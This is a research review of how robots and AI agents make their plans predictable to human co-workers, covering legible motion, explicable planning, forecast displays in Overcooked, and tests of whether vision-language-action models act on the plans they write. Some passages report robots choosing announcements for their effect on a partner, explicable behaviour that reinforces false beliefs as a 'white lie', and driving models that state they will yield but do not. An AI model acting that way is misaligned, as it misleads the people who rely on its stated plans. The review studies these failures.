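Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built both ways of coordinating into the software agents in *Too many cooks*, which prepare meals in a simulated kitchen. The agents can't communicate, so each infers from the others' movements which part of the recipe they are working on. When two agents are working on different parts, each predicts the other using a simple model in which the other doesn't anticipate its moves, and chooses its best response. When they are working on the same part, each calculates the best actions for both, as though a single planner controlled them, and carries out its own share. This lets them pass things across a counter, for instance.

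Wang and colleagues compared the full program with agents that never worked on the same part of the recipe. Those agents completed 61% of the work on average, while the full program completed 98%. Sharing was valuable in these kitchens because an agent that could reach the tomatoes might not be able to reach the knife. The gap would probably be smaller in a stockroom where the jobs are separate. But when two agents had to do a task together, responding well to a prediction of what the partner would do was not enough.

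The computer scientists Grosz and Kraus (1996) found a related difficulty in SharedPlans, a formal theory of how agents collaborate. An earlier version assumed that every group action breaks down directly into actions by individual members, and it could not properly describe activities that involve joint work at several levels or how members fit their individual plans together with the group's plan. In the revised theory, the agents are committed to the joint activity and can begin it while they know only part of how they will do it.

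This last feature is a problem for the third premise, because a forecast can't include a plan that doesn't exist yet. Bratman makes the same point about individuals. Someone who decides to visit his sister in Boston next month will buy a ticket now and decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Similarly, the co-worker and the robot might start clearing a set of shelves on Monday, aiming to finish by Friday. The robot has no plan yet for Thursday's trips, so she can't base her own plans on them. She can instead rely on the robot's policy, if that policy is to fill in the details in a way that fits with what she is doing by then.

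### When someone needs help

On Bratman's account, a person who intends that two people travel together is under some rational pressure to help the other with the luggage, because part of what he intends is that the other gets there. The stockroom robot has no such disposition. None of its four states includes whether the co-worker needs help, so if she drops a stack of boxes beside the shelves, it will carry on as before. She can't tell this from the plan ⟨take A, take A, take A⟩, since a helpful robot would have announced the same plan, but she could learn it from the policy by noticing that no state in the table covers her needing help.

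She may also need to help the robot. Suppose it is standing at the shelves with a low battery while a trolley blocks corridor A, and it correctly forecasts that it will wait until the corridor is free. She can move the trolley. If she knew that it was waiting because its battery was low, she might fit a charged one instead, and the robot would also go round the next blockage.

The formula can't show this gap because it compares only the options she has already thought of. A forecast tells her how each of those would turn out, while a reason can suggest options she hadn't considered. The robot could forecast unprompted what it would do with a new battery, but only if its designers had foreseen that she might be able to supply one.

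### When goals differ

The best-response formula works whatever the robot is trying to achieve, as long as the forecast is right. In one version of Bratman's story, the stranger would like to thwart the person beside him and is looking for a way to do it, but he walks along peacefully because he knows that he can't. A correct forecast of his walk is enough to avoid bumping into him, but not to decide whether to ask him to hold a suitcase, since that would give him the opportunity he lacks.

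A difference in goals therefore matters when the person's own choice changes what the other party can do, but most differences are harmless. The *Shared Agency* entry gives the example of rival parties that pass laws together even though each finds the other's reasons unacceptable. It also suggests that an activity may no longer count as shared if one participant joined to control the other.

Shared goals also reduce how much the co-worker has to predict. If she knows that the robot loses points for her minutes as well as its own, she can leave many details open and expect it to handle them fairly well. If it loses points only for its own minutes, as the stockroom robot does, she has to check every case where its convenience conflicts with hers. If its designers let it choose announcements for their effect on her, she would also have some reason to doubt them. For example, a robot that delivers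 faster when she stays out of corridor A would gain by always announcing that it will take A.

### Forecasts reissued as events unfold

The natural defence against most of these objections is that the robot can issue a new forecast whenever something changes. If a trolley appears in corridor A, the robot announces that it is now taking B. If the co-worker asks it to bring the heavy box first, it announces the new order. Nobody needs to know what the robot would do in every state, as long as it always reports in time what it is going to do.

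There are good reasons to keep forecasts current. Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, argue that agents often can't coordinate fully in advance, because their surroundings are unpredictable and their partners may do unexpected things, so they have to keep inferring each other's intentions as they work. Wang and colleagues tested the benefit by comparing their cooking agents with agents that didn't update their beliefs from what the others did. In teams of two, the agents that updated needed 35.3 steps on average and those that didn't needed 37.6, a difference that could be chance. In teams of three, the advantage was clearer, with averages of 34.5 and 41.3. These agents revised their predictions by watching, which is harder than listening to a robot announce its plans, so good announcements might help more.

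But a new forecast is useful only if it arrives while the person can still change what she is doing. Suppose she hears that the robot will take A, so she enters corridor B with the wide load. A minute later the robot finishes loading, finds A occupied and announces that it will take B. The announcement is prompt and correct, but she is already halfway down B. The robot couldn't update its forecast until it detected that A was occupied. If she had known that the robot goes round when A is occupied, and had noticed a colleague pushing a trolley towards A before she set out, she could have predicted the change earlier than the robot did.

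Partners have much less time to respond when they control the same object. Sebanz and colleagues describe an experiment by Knoblich and Jordan in which people had to keep a circle on top of a moving dot that reversed abruptly at the edges of a screen. One person could only speed the circle up and the other could only slow it down. It was best to brake before the dot reached the edge, so partners who waited to see what happened were too late. With practice, pairs did as well as individuals, but only if tones let them hear the timing of each other's button presses. A robot helping to carry a crate would pose the same problem, because a spoken warning takes longer than a stumble. The pairs learned each other's timing rather than each other's reasons, so the experiment supports the view that good prediction is enough for this kind of task.

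At the other extreme, people make some decisions long before the robot has anything to forecast. Suppose the manager decides on Monday to close corridor A all Friday for floor repairs. On Friday, the robot's battery is low when the first box is ready. The table gives "wait" for that state, so the robot waits a minute, finds the corridor still closed, and waits again. Each minute it can correctly announce that it is waiting for corridor A to clear, but that is four days too late for the manager to change the date of the repairs or arrange for a charged battery. A conditional forecast would have been enough on Monday if the manager had thought to ask what the robot would do about a closed corridor, and someone who had read the table would have known to ask.

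## How robots make their plans predictable, and what this does for joint work

A robot can communicate its plan by announcing it, drawing it on a screen, or moving in a way that lets people work it out. Using movement takes no words or extra equipment, which helps in a noisy stockroom, and people draw conclusions from a robot's movements anyway. Much of the research on predictable robots therefore concerns how they should move.

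### Goals and motions

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had often assumed go together. Motion is *legible* if someone who doesn't know the robot's goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the early part of the motion, and *predictable* if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. Handwriting can differ in the same way. People with messy handwriting may write legibly when they want others to read it, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl.

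Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both properties into formulas by assuming that people expect a robot to be efficient. Let C(ξ) be the cost of a path ξ, such as its length. The predictability of the whole path is

exp(−C(ξ)),

so the cheapest path is the most predictable. For legibility, let ξ be only the part of the path that the person has seen so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she gives to a goal G is

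P(G | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | G) P(G),

where P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand. P(ξ | G) is high if ξ is a good start to a trip to G. To get exact values, one has to add up every path the robot could take to each goal. If we keep only the cheapest, P(ξ | G) is proportional to e^(−d), where d is how much longer the trip to G becomes if it starts with ξ.

Suppose the stockroom has two packing tables, each 10 metres from the shelves. The robot is going to the left one, but the co-worker at first thinks both are equally likely. Here are three ways it could set out, with invented lengths.

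| First part of the path | Whole trip, if to the left table | Whole trip, if to the right table | Chance she gives the left table | Predictability compared with the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight towards the left table | 10 m | 10.5 m | 62% | 1 |
| slight swing to the left | 10.3 m | 11.5 m | 77% | 0.74 |
| wide loop to the left | 20 m | 23 m | 95% | 0.00005 |

The straight path is the most predictable but the least legible, because a robot going to the right table could reasonably start the same way. If the robot swings to the left, it walks 30 centimetres further but makes its goal clearer. Dragan and colleagues found in experiments that predictability and legibility can conflict in this way.

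The last row looks wrong, because nobody who saw a robot set off on a 20-metre loop would be 95% sure it was heading for a table 10 metres away. The formula gives this result because it compares the left table only with the right one, and the loop is an even worse way to reach the right one. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, deal with this by limiting how far the robot may depart from the expected path. In tests with novice users, exaggerating the motion within the limit made it more legible. Exaggerating it beyond the limit confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

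### Plans that match what people expect

A plan is *explicable* if it matches what the person expects of the robot, even if she expects it for the wrong reasons. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the robot choose the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π′),

where π′ is the plan that the person expects, dist measures how different the two plans are, and α sets how much the difference matters. One of their examples is a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs might be cheapest for a robot that has trouble moving around, but the people in the room would be alarmed.

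The robot can't observe what people expect, so Zhang and colleagues train a program on examples in which people say which task, if any, each action serves. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that people can assign to a task. In one example, a rover picks up a box next to a storage area, moves away as if to look at something, and moves straight back. An observer can make sense of the move away but not the move back. Zhang and colleagues also define predictability as the share of steps at which the observer correctly names the next task. The word has a slightly different meaning in work on motion.

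Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, likewise minimise the cost of the plan plus its distance from the expected plan. They estimate this distance with three measures, which compare the two plans' actions, which actions make which later actions possible, and the states the robot passes through. They fit these measures to people's judgements of which actions were explicable. A plan's score is the share of its actions that make sense to people, so it can fall as the plan goes on. If a self-driving car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator, the first two actions make sense and the third doesn't, so the score drops from 1 to 2/3.

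The first measure is 1 minus the fraction of the different actions in the two plans that appear in both. Suppose corridor A is blocked, the battery is high, and the co-worker wrongly believes that the stockroom robot waits at every blockage. She expects ⟨load, wait, take A, unload⟩, while the robot's best plan is ⟨load, take B, unload⟩. The plans share two of five actions, so the distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The detour loses 3 points and waiting loses 5 on average. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the detour scores 3 + 0.6α and waiting scores 5, so the robot will wait if α is above about 3.3.

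The co-worker is then no longer surprised, but each time the robot waits, she gets more evidence for her false belief about its policy. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* that such behaviour can count as deception, because it reinforces incorrect ideas about the robot. They add that one could call it a white lie, since it is only meant to make the interaction easier. They also suggest a stricter version in which the robot chooses, from the plans that are optimal for it, the one closest to what the person expects. The stockroom robot would then take the detour, because waiting isn't optimal.

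### One property without another

The earlier formulas left out the possibility that the person thinks the robot has broken down or is doing something she hasn't thought of. Sreedharan and colleagues add this possibility to bring legibility, predictability and explicability into one framework. They represent it by a hypothesis under which every path has the same small probability. A path is explicable to the extent that the person can attribute it to one of her other hypotheses, and legible to the extent that she gives a high probability to the robot's actual goal.

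This fixes the problem with the wide loop. Suppose the co-worker starts by giving a probability of 1% to "something else" and 49.5% to each table. Suppose also that under "something else" every path has a hundredth of the weight that the straight path has for a robot going to the left table. After the slight swing, she still gives the left table 77%. After the wide loop, she gives it only 18% and "something else" 81%, so the loop is now neither explicable nor legible.

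Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an office robot that can move only down, left or right and never revisits a square. The floor manager believes that it is fetching either coffee or the mail. The robot takes a roundabout path from which it can still reach the coffee but not the mail. If those are the only two goals, the path is perfectly legible, because it rules out the mail. But it is inexplicable, because a robot that wanted coffee would have gone there directly. If the manager thinks there may be other goals, she may wonder whether the robot is going to empty the bin, and then the path is not legible either.

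They tested this by showing online participants one of two paths and asking what the robot's goal was. The instructions mentioned that it might have other tasks, and the map included a plant and a bin. Of the 30 people who saw the roundabout path and passed a comprehension check, 27 answered that the goal was neither the coffee nor the mail. Of the 31 who saw a more direct path, 28 correctly answered coffee. The mention of other tasks may have encouraged people to answer "neither", but the roundabout path must have mattered too, because nearly everyone who saw the direct path named the coffee.

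Sreedharan and colleagues describe another path in the same office as highly predictable after five steps, but neither explicable nor legible. The manager can foresee the robot's remaining steps without knowing its goal or why it took that route, which is enough if she only needs to keep out of its way.

Explicability also depends on what else the robot could have done. In a separate test, 22 people saw a robot take the same detour on two nearly identical maps, one of which had more alternatives closer to the direct route. People found the detour slightly more surprising on that map (8.2 against 7.6, on a scale from 0 to 10). If people are surprised when a robot ignores better options, a designer can make its behaviour less surprising by rearranging the room as well as by changing the robot's plan.

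### First actions that make the rest easy to predict

People who work with a robot often know its goal and need to know how it will go about it. Someone cooking with a household robot may know that it is going to cut the vegetables, but not which ones it will cut first. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, therefore define *t-predictability*. It is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the robot's first t actions will correctly infer all the remaining ones:

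P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, aₜ),

where S is the starting state, G is the goal and a₁ to a_T are the actions of the plan. If t is 0, the observer has to predict the whole plan from the goal, which is ordinary predictability. With legibility, the robot has a fixed goal and looks for a path that conveys it. With t-predictability, the robot may also change what it conveys, by choosing a different ending that is easier to guess.

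To calculate t-predictability, Fisac and colleagues assume that people expect the robot to be roughly efficient. They give each way of finishing the task a weight of exp(−βc), where c is its cost and β is how strongly people expect the robot to choose efficient options. The t-predictability is the weight of the robot's actual ending divided by the total weight of all possible endings.

Suppose the stockroom robot has to empty several bins in one round, and the co-worker wants to reach the last bin before it does. These figures are invented, with costs in minutes and β equal to 1. If the robot starts with the nearest bin, there are two sensible orders for the rest, which cost 10 and 11. The cheaper order has a probability of

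e^(−10) / (e^(−10) + e^(−11)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 73%.

If the robot starts with a bin that is a minute further away, the two orders take 10 and 14 minutes, and the probability of the shorter one is 1 / (1 + e^(−4)), or about 98%. If the co-worker loses five minutes when she guesses wrong, she loses an average of 1.35 minutes (27% of five) in the first case and 0.1 minutes (2% of five) in the second. The robot's extra minute therefore saves her about a minute and a quarter on average.

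In the model, 73% is the chance that a person names the right order. Someone who could calculate the length of every route would do better, because the robot always takes the shortest one, but people misjudge distances when the routes are nearly the same length.

The formula leaves out the cost of the first t actions because that cost is the same however the robot finishes, and so cancels. A robot that maximises t-predictability alone would therefore choose a very wasteful start if it made the remaining actions even slightly easier to predict.

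Comparing every possible ending can also take a long time. Fisac and colleagues tried adding up only the most efficient ones in 270 randomly generated layouts. The robot chose the same plan as with the full calculation in 242 layouts when one action was observed, and in 263 when two were. Where the plans differed, the quick method's plan was on average 99% as predictable as the best one.

### Testing t-predictability with people

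Fisac and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people predicted the order in which a robot would visit five or six targets. The robot used one of three planners. One took the shortest route, and the other two made the rest of the route as easy as possible to predict after the first target or after the second. Each participant saw zero, one or two of the robot's moves before ordering the remaining targets. The researchers excluded 42 people who failed attention checks, which left 200 for the analysis.

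People predicted best when the planner was designed for the number of moves they saw. After one move, they did better with the one-move planner than with the two-move planner or the shortest route. After two moves, they did better with the two-move planner than with the shortest route, but not clearly better than with the one-move planner. The model's predicted success rates correlated with people's actual rates at 0.87. The researchers had chosen layouts where the model predicted a large benefit, so the gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary room.

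People didn't always like the robot when they could predict it. Many who had seen two moves were confused or frustrated by the two-move planner's odd start, even though it helped them predict the rest. Those who had seen fewer moves disliked the planner more, and one wanted to "beat this robot against a wall." Fisac and colleagues expect a weighted combination of the different values of t to work best in practice.

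They then tested whether better prediction helps people do a job. Fourteen people each used a phone to steer a small toy robot while a larger robot drove to five power sources on its own. The person had to get the toy to the third, fourth and fifth sources and jam a sensor at each before the larger robot arrived. Each participant did this four times with a robot that took the shortest route and four times with one that made its route clear after the first target. People completed the task more often with the clearer robot and predicted its order better, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. This time the layouts included some in which online participants had predicted the shortest-route robot better.

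The task suits the argument that predicting the plan is enough, because a person who knows the order of the last three sources has everything she needs from the robot. But she can infer that order from the first move only if she knows that the robot prefers short routes. In the online experiment, people practised finding quick routes themselves before watching the robots.

Legible and t-predictable motion therefore work only if the observer has a fairly good idea of what the robot is trying to minimize, which is one of the reasons behind its policy. Suppose the stockroom robot starts its round with a distant bin because it needs to pass the charging point. A co-worker who doesn't know about the battery may take the first bin as a clue to the order of the others and guess wrong. People who learn the plan from an announcement or a screen don't need to know any of the robot's reasons.

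### What a robot's motion should convey

Experiments with physical robots suggest that clearer motion improves joint work. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved task performance and people's trust and comfort. In a related experiment by Dragan, Bauman, Forlizzi and Srinivasa, people had to act on their guess about the robot's goal. They worked more fluently when the motion was legible, and preferred legible motion to motion that took the most efficient path or only avoided obstacles.

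A person walking towards a robot in a corridor needs to know on which side it will pass. They usually don't care about its destination, which is already clear if the robot is driving straight towards one end of the corridor. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared these two kinds of information in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. Their 45 participants walked back and forth along a hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot drove in the opposite direction.

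People walked more smoothly when the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on than when it showed the robot's destination. They also rated the robot as more competent and the encounter as less mentally and physically demanding. This was especially true when the robot could change sides in response to the person. A pedestrian who knows which side the robot will take can choose her own path, and knowing its destination or its reasons would not help her further.

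In a second study, also with 45 people, the researchers distracted some of the pedestrians. Legible motion still helped them walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot didn't consistently improve. Goyal and colleagues represent distraction by dividing all costs by a number λ, which is larger for less attentive people. In the example of the two packing tables, the slight swing left the co-worker 77% sure of the left table. If λ is 3 instead of 1, she is only 60% sure, so the robot would have to exaggerate more to make her as sure as before.

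For tasks made up of separate actions, making a plan legible can make it less efficient. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, used standard planning software to generate up to 200 different plans for a goal and picked the plan that best distinguished that goal from three other possible goals. Across nine kinds of planning problem, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the most efficient plans and had 2.09 times the plan cost.

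The gain in legibility varied widely. In one version of a block-stacking problem, plans became 2.4 times as legible but more than six times as long, partly because the robot could repeat actions that pointed to its goal. In one version of an intrusion-detection problem, no plan was more legible than the most efficient one. A strong penalty for inefficiency kept the plans short but removed almost all of the gain in legibility. Persiani and Hellström measured legibility with a model of an observer, so their figures might overstate how clear the longer plans would be to people.

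Recent work gives designers more control over how much a robot's motion conveys. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a *diffusion model*, a program that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data, to produce motions ranging from ambiguous to distinct. Earlier methods mostly aimed for a single motion that was as legible as possible. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that help a person achieve their own goal, such as an arm they partly steer. The robot's motion shows which goal it has inferred and how confident it is, so a person who sees the arm drift towards the wrong cup can correct it early.

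### Showing the next actions on a screen

A robot can also display its plan directly. Macciò, Carfì and Mastrogiovanni (2022) used a headset to show people what the robot was going to do, which significantly improved their work with it. *ARTHUR* (2025), which describes a system for designing such displays, cites similar work by Ganesan and colleagues, who projected images into a shared workspace, and by Gruenefeld and colleagues, who showed a robot arm's intended motion in a headset.

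These displays need a plan to show. Many learned policies don't produce one, because they choose a single action at each step and hold no commitment to later ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, solved this by training a second program to forecast what the first would do. (They are a different team from the one behind *Too many cooks*, though they also used a simulated kitchen.)

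Their experiment used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players make onion soup together. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. The players share a score, so they have no reason to compete, but they can't stand on the same square and can easily get in each other's way. A person controlled one player and a learned policy controlled the other.

The researchers trained two such policies. The first learned by playing with copies of itself, which tends to make a player skilled but take little account of its partner. The second learned by playing with a variety of partners, which makes it more cooperative. For each policy, the researchers recorded games with artificial partners of different skill levels and trained a forecasting program on the recordings. During a game, this program had no access to the policy itself and used the last ten steps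 to predict the artificial player's next three actions. The screen showed these predictions as arrows and icons where the player would probably be.

The 87 participants were in three groups. One saw no forecasts, one saw random forecasts, and one saw the trained program's forecasts. Each participant played one 80-second game with each artificial player in each of five kitchens. After the researchers removed a few broken games, 860 remained.

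In four of the five kitchens, people who saw the trained forecasts scored significantly higher than those who saw none. They also said they could better tell what their partner was going to do. Random forecasts didn't help, so people weren't doing better just because there were arrows on the screen. The trained forecasts helped with both the cooperative player and the self-centred one.

Forecasts made no significant difference in the fifth kitchen. Its layout made it obvious that one player should fill the pots and the other serve the soup, and most teams divided the work this way. The two players' paths hardly crossed, so a person's best move rarely depended on what the partner did next.

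We would expect this pattern if a person uses a forecast to choose her best response. If her partner is about to carry soup to the counter and could go either way round an obstacle, she can step aside once the forecast shows which way it will go. Wang and colleagues describe cases like this, including one in which the two artificial players chose different routes in a similar situation. The forecast doesn't help her if she would make the same move whichever way her partner went.

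The study is good evidence that predicting the plan is enough for cooperation. Three correct arrows were enough to improve the team's score, although nobody told the participants how the policies worked or why the players made their choices. Even the forecasting program had learned only from behaviour.

However, the evidence covers only one kind of cooperation. The game ran at five steps a second, so three actions covered six-tenths of a second, which is long enough to avoid a collision but not to decide who should do which job for the rest of the game. The researchers also compared forecasts only with no forecasts or random ones, so we don't know whether people would have scored higher still if they had learned the partner's policy.

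The forecasts were also less accurate with people than with the artificial partners. The table gives the share of individual actions that the program predicted correctly.

| Kitchen | Self-centred player, artificial partner | Self-centred player, person | Cooperative player, artificial partner | Cooperative player, person | Did forecasts raise scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 79% | 82% | 90% | 87% | yes |
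| Double Rings | 71% | 62% | 88% | 78% | yes |
| Double Counters | 74% | 66% | 85% | 77% | yes |
| Matrix | 76% | 60% | 77% | 77% | yes |
| Clear Division | 73% | 78% | 91% | 83% | no |

Wang and colleagues write that accuracy was lower with people in eight of the ten combinations of player and kitchen, though their figures show a fall in only seven. They suggest that people behave in more varied ways than artificial partners, so situations arise that the forecasting program wasn't trained on. The artificial player's next action also depends on what the person does. If she blocks its way, it can't make the move the screen has just shown.

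In the Matrix kitchen with the self-centred player, the program predicted 60% of single actions correctly. If its errors were independent, all three arrows in a forecast would be right only about 22% of the time. Forecasts still raised scores in that kitchen, perhaps because a person can use the first arrow even if the third is wrong, and the program draws new arrows at every step.

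## Robots that announce a plan their policy does not keep to

The artificial cooks in Wang and colleagues' experiment had no plan of their own to display, because each followed a *reactive policy*, which makes a new choice at every step. A designer could still make such a robot say "I am going to fetch an onion" whenever that is its current choice. The statement would be true, but the robot would choose again a tenth of a second later, and the statement would not affect that choice.

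People hear an announced plan as a promise. If a colleague says she will fetch the onion, the others expect her to bring it, or at least to tell them if she changes her mind, so they get the dishes.

Suppose a robot chooses ten times a second, with a 2% chance each time of dropping its current subtask. It finishes a two-second subtask with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%, and a six-second subtask with probability 0.98^60, or about 30%. Most announcements of the six-second subtask would therefore turn out wrong, though each was accurate when the robot made it.

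A reactive policy can still be predictable. The stockroom robot also makes a new choice for every box, but anyone who knows that corridor A will stay free can safely predict that the robot will take A for the next three boxes. Problems arise when the robot's current choice is used as a forecast, because this makes an explanation of its current status sound like a plan.

### A cooking agent that announced its subtasks

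In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (AAMAS 2026), Fernandes and Sardinha tested such announcements in the soup-making game Overcooked. Their agent has two levels. A "manager" picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", and a "worker" turns the subtask into movements. The manager picks again at every time step, ten times a second. It has no model of what will happen next, so it doesn't look ahead.

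The messages came directly from the manager's choices. In a pilot with eight graduate students, the agent reported its choice at every step, and the students couldn't follow the messages or respond to them. The manager often changed its choice even when the work was going smoothly. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore limited the messages to four situations, each with its own templates.

| Trigger | When it applies | Example of a template |
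|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is on the agent's target square or close to its path | "Moving around you to [subtask]" |
| Critical path | The subtask is essential for progress, such as adding the last onion | "I'll [subtask]" |
| Distance | The agent has moved a set number of squares since its last message | "I'm going to [subtask]" |
| Subtask change | The manager has switched to a new subtask | "Now I'll [subtask]" |

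After each message, the agent stayed silent for at least six seconds. This limited the number of messages but could also hide a change of subtask. The manager makes about 60 choices in six seconds, so if it dropped the announced subtask after one second, the person would hear nothing about it for at least another five.

The 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, each played four 80-second games in a kitchen with a counter in the middle. One group got no messages, one read messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and one heard the same messages in a synthetic voice. Afterwards, all participants rated the agent on several scales, including one for their bond with it as a working partner.

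| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Average improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People who got messages scored 114 on average, against 125 for those who got none, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). But the study was too small to show that messages make no difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The groups with messages seemed to improve faster, but this could also be due to chance.

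Bond ratings were significantly lower with speech than with text or no messages, even after correcting for the 13 scales tested. Ratings with text and with no messages did not differ clearly. The speech result needs replication because the speech group had only ten people and it appears only in the full version of the paper. The short version that Fernandes and Sardinha published in the conference proceedings reports no significant effect on any of these ratings.

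Fernandes and Sardinha think that a voice makes the agent seem like a partner whose statements are commitments, and that people felt let down when the manager didn't keep them. One participant noticed that in the last two games the agent repeatedly announced one thing and did another. The participant began to watch what it did instead of relying on what it said. This is good evidence of the mismatch, but the participant was in the text group, whose bond with the agent hardly fell. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that text is easier to miss, and several people in that group said they hadn't noticed the messages until late in the experiment.

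One participant in the speech group had expected to get more in sync with the agent over time, but felt it blocked them more with each game. Another said the agent was cooperating, since it worked towards the team's goal and announced its next action, but that they couldn't coordinate with it. This second participant wanted to divide up the tasks, which requires an agent that can keep to a role for more than a moment.

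These comments fit the interpretation, but the experiment could not test it because all three groups played with the same reactive agent. The voice, which depended on the participant's browser, may just have been unpleasant, and Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that its quality could have lowered the ratings. They rule out distraction because the text and speech groups reported similar mental workloads, but with 14 people in one group and ten in the other, they would probably have detected only a very large difference. A better test would be to give the same voice to an agent that finishes the subtasks it announces and check whether the bond recovers.

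### Robots that write a plan before they move

Some vision-language-action models use *embodied chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which the model describes the scene and its next steps in words, then generates a movement with those words as part of its input. A robot told to turn on a stove might write that its arm is near the stove and that it now has to turn the knob. People can read this text, and it looks like the plan that a reactive policy lacks.

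We can write the process as

π(z, a | o) = π(z | o) π(a | z, o),

where o is what the model receives (the camera images and the instruction), z is the text and a is the action. The last term contains both z and o. The model may therefore base its movement on the text, or go straight from the image to the movement and ignore the text.

Whether the announced plan affects the robot's movement matters less to someone who only wants to predict the robot, because a plan that always matches the movement is a good forecast either way. But if she wants to correct the robot by editing its plan, the plan has to affect the movement.

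In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) measured how well the plans that a driving model states match the paths it produces. The model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it, and then produces a path. Another AI model, whose judgements mostly agreed with those of human annotators, compared the text and the path in about 20,000 recorded driving scenes. After the driving model was trained on annotated examples, its path fitted the named manoeuvre 60% of the time and the justification 43% of the time. Further training that rewarded both consistency and accurate driving raised these figures to 83% and 71%, but the paths were about 4% less accurate than after training for accuracy alone.

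The mismatches can be dangerous. Foutter and colleagues edited a falling cyclist into the road in one scene. One model generated a plan to slow down but then sped up. Another, Alpamayo 1.5, generated a plan to yield but steered without braking.

To find out whether the text affects the movement, researchers have to change the text and keep the rest of the input fixed. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* with DeepThinkVLA, which writes new text after every ten simulation steps. They used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the robot couldn't identify its task from the image alone. In some runs they replaced object names in the text, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box."

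| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 97.3% |
| correct | names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| wrong | generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| wrong | generated from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Correct text raised the success rate under a wrong instruction by 48 percentage points, so the text clearly affected the movement. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a stronger effect that would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points.

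In the runs in the second row, the reasoning named the wrong objects throughout, but the robot still completed the instructed task about three times in four. A person who relied on the written plan to predict the robot would have been wrong in most of these runs. In three other groups of tasks, where the robot depended less on language to know its goal, the wrong names reduced success by only 3 to 6 points.

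Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also corrected DeepThinkVLA's text. The share of accurate statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69% to 90%, but the robot was hardly any better at its tasks. They describe Trinh and colleagues' work as showing that the robot's movements depend on which objects the text names, but not on the order of the steps or on words about location. If so, a person can't rely on the text to tell her the order in which the robot will act, which is much of what she wants from a plan.

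The same kind of correction worked better with Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this with text about the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. In 300 difficult simulated drives, a program that steered the model towards correct reasoning reduced the collision rate by 30%. But the same model failed to brake for the cyclist after writing that it would yield, so the text can affect its driving without reliably controlling it.

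Other studies of driving models have found different effects from removing the text and from falsifying it. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the written reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route reduced them a lot. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues found that replacing the reasoning with an incorrect version reduced a score for navigation decisions from 72% to 12%. A model may do well without any text and still follow false text when given it.

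Lin and colleagues then had the model choose its action first and explain it afterwards. Models performed better this way, both in driving and in handling objects. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that written reasoning helps when it shapes what the model learns, and that just writing more of it doesn't. If designers follow this advice, people will no longer be able to correct a robot by editing its plan, because the robot will have chosen its action before writing the text. The text can still describe the action accurately.

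Numerical plans can have the same problem. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one part of the model outputs a series of target positions for a robot arm, each with a duration, and another part generates the movements between them. Erasing a target position changed the movement only 0.6% as much as redrawing the random numbers used to generate the movement, and the robot succeeded just as often. After they redesigned and retrained the system, erasing the targets reduced success by 7.4 percentage points on one group of tasks. If a screen had shown the first system's targets, they might often have matched the arm's movements, because both parts of the model learned from the same demonstrations. But correcting a mistaken target on the screen would have had almost no effect on the movement.

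This evidence is thin. It comes from a few models, mostly in simulations or recorded driving, and two of the tests used the same model. The researchers measured how well the robots and cars performed and whether the text matched the movement, but not whether people who read the text could predict what would happen. The results also vary so much between models and tasks that a written plan deserves little trust until someone has tested it on the particular robot and task.

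### Making an announcement reliable

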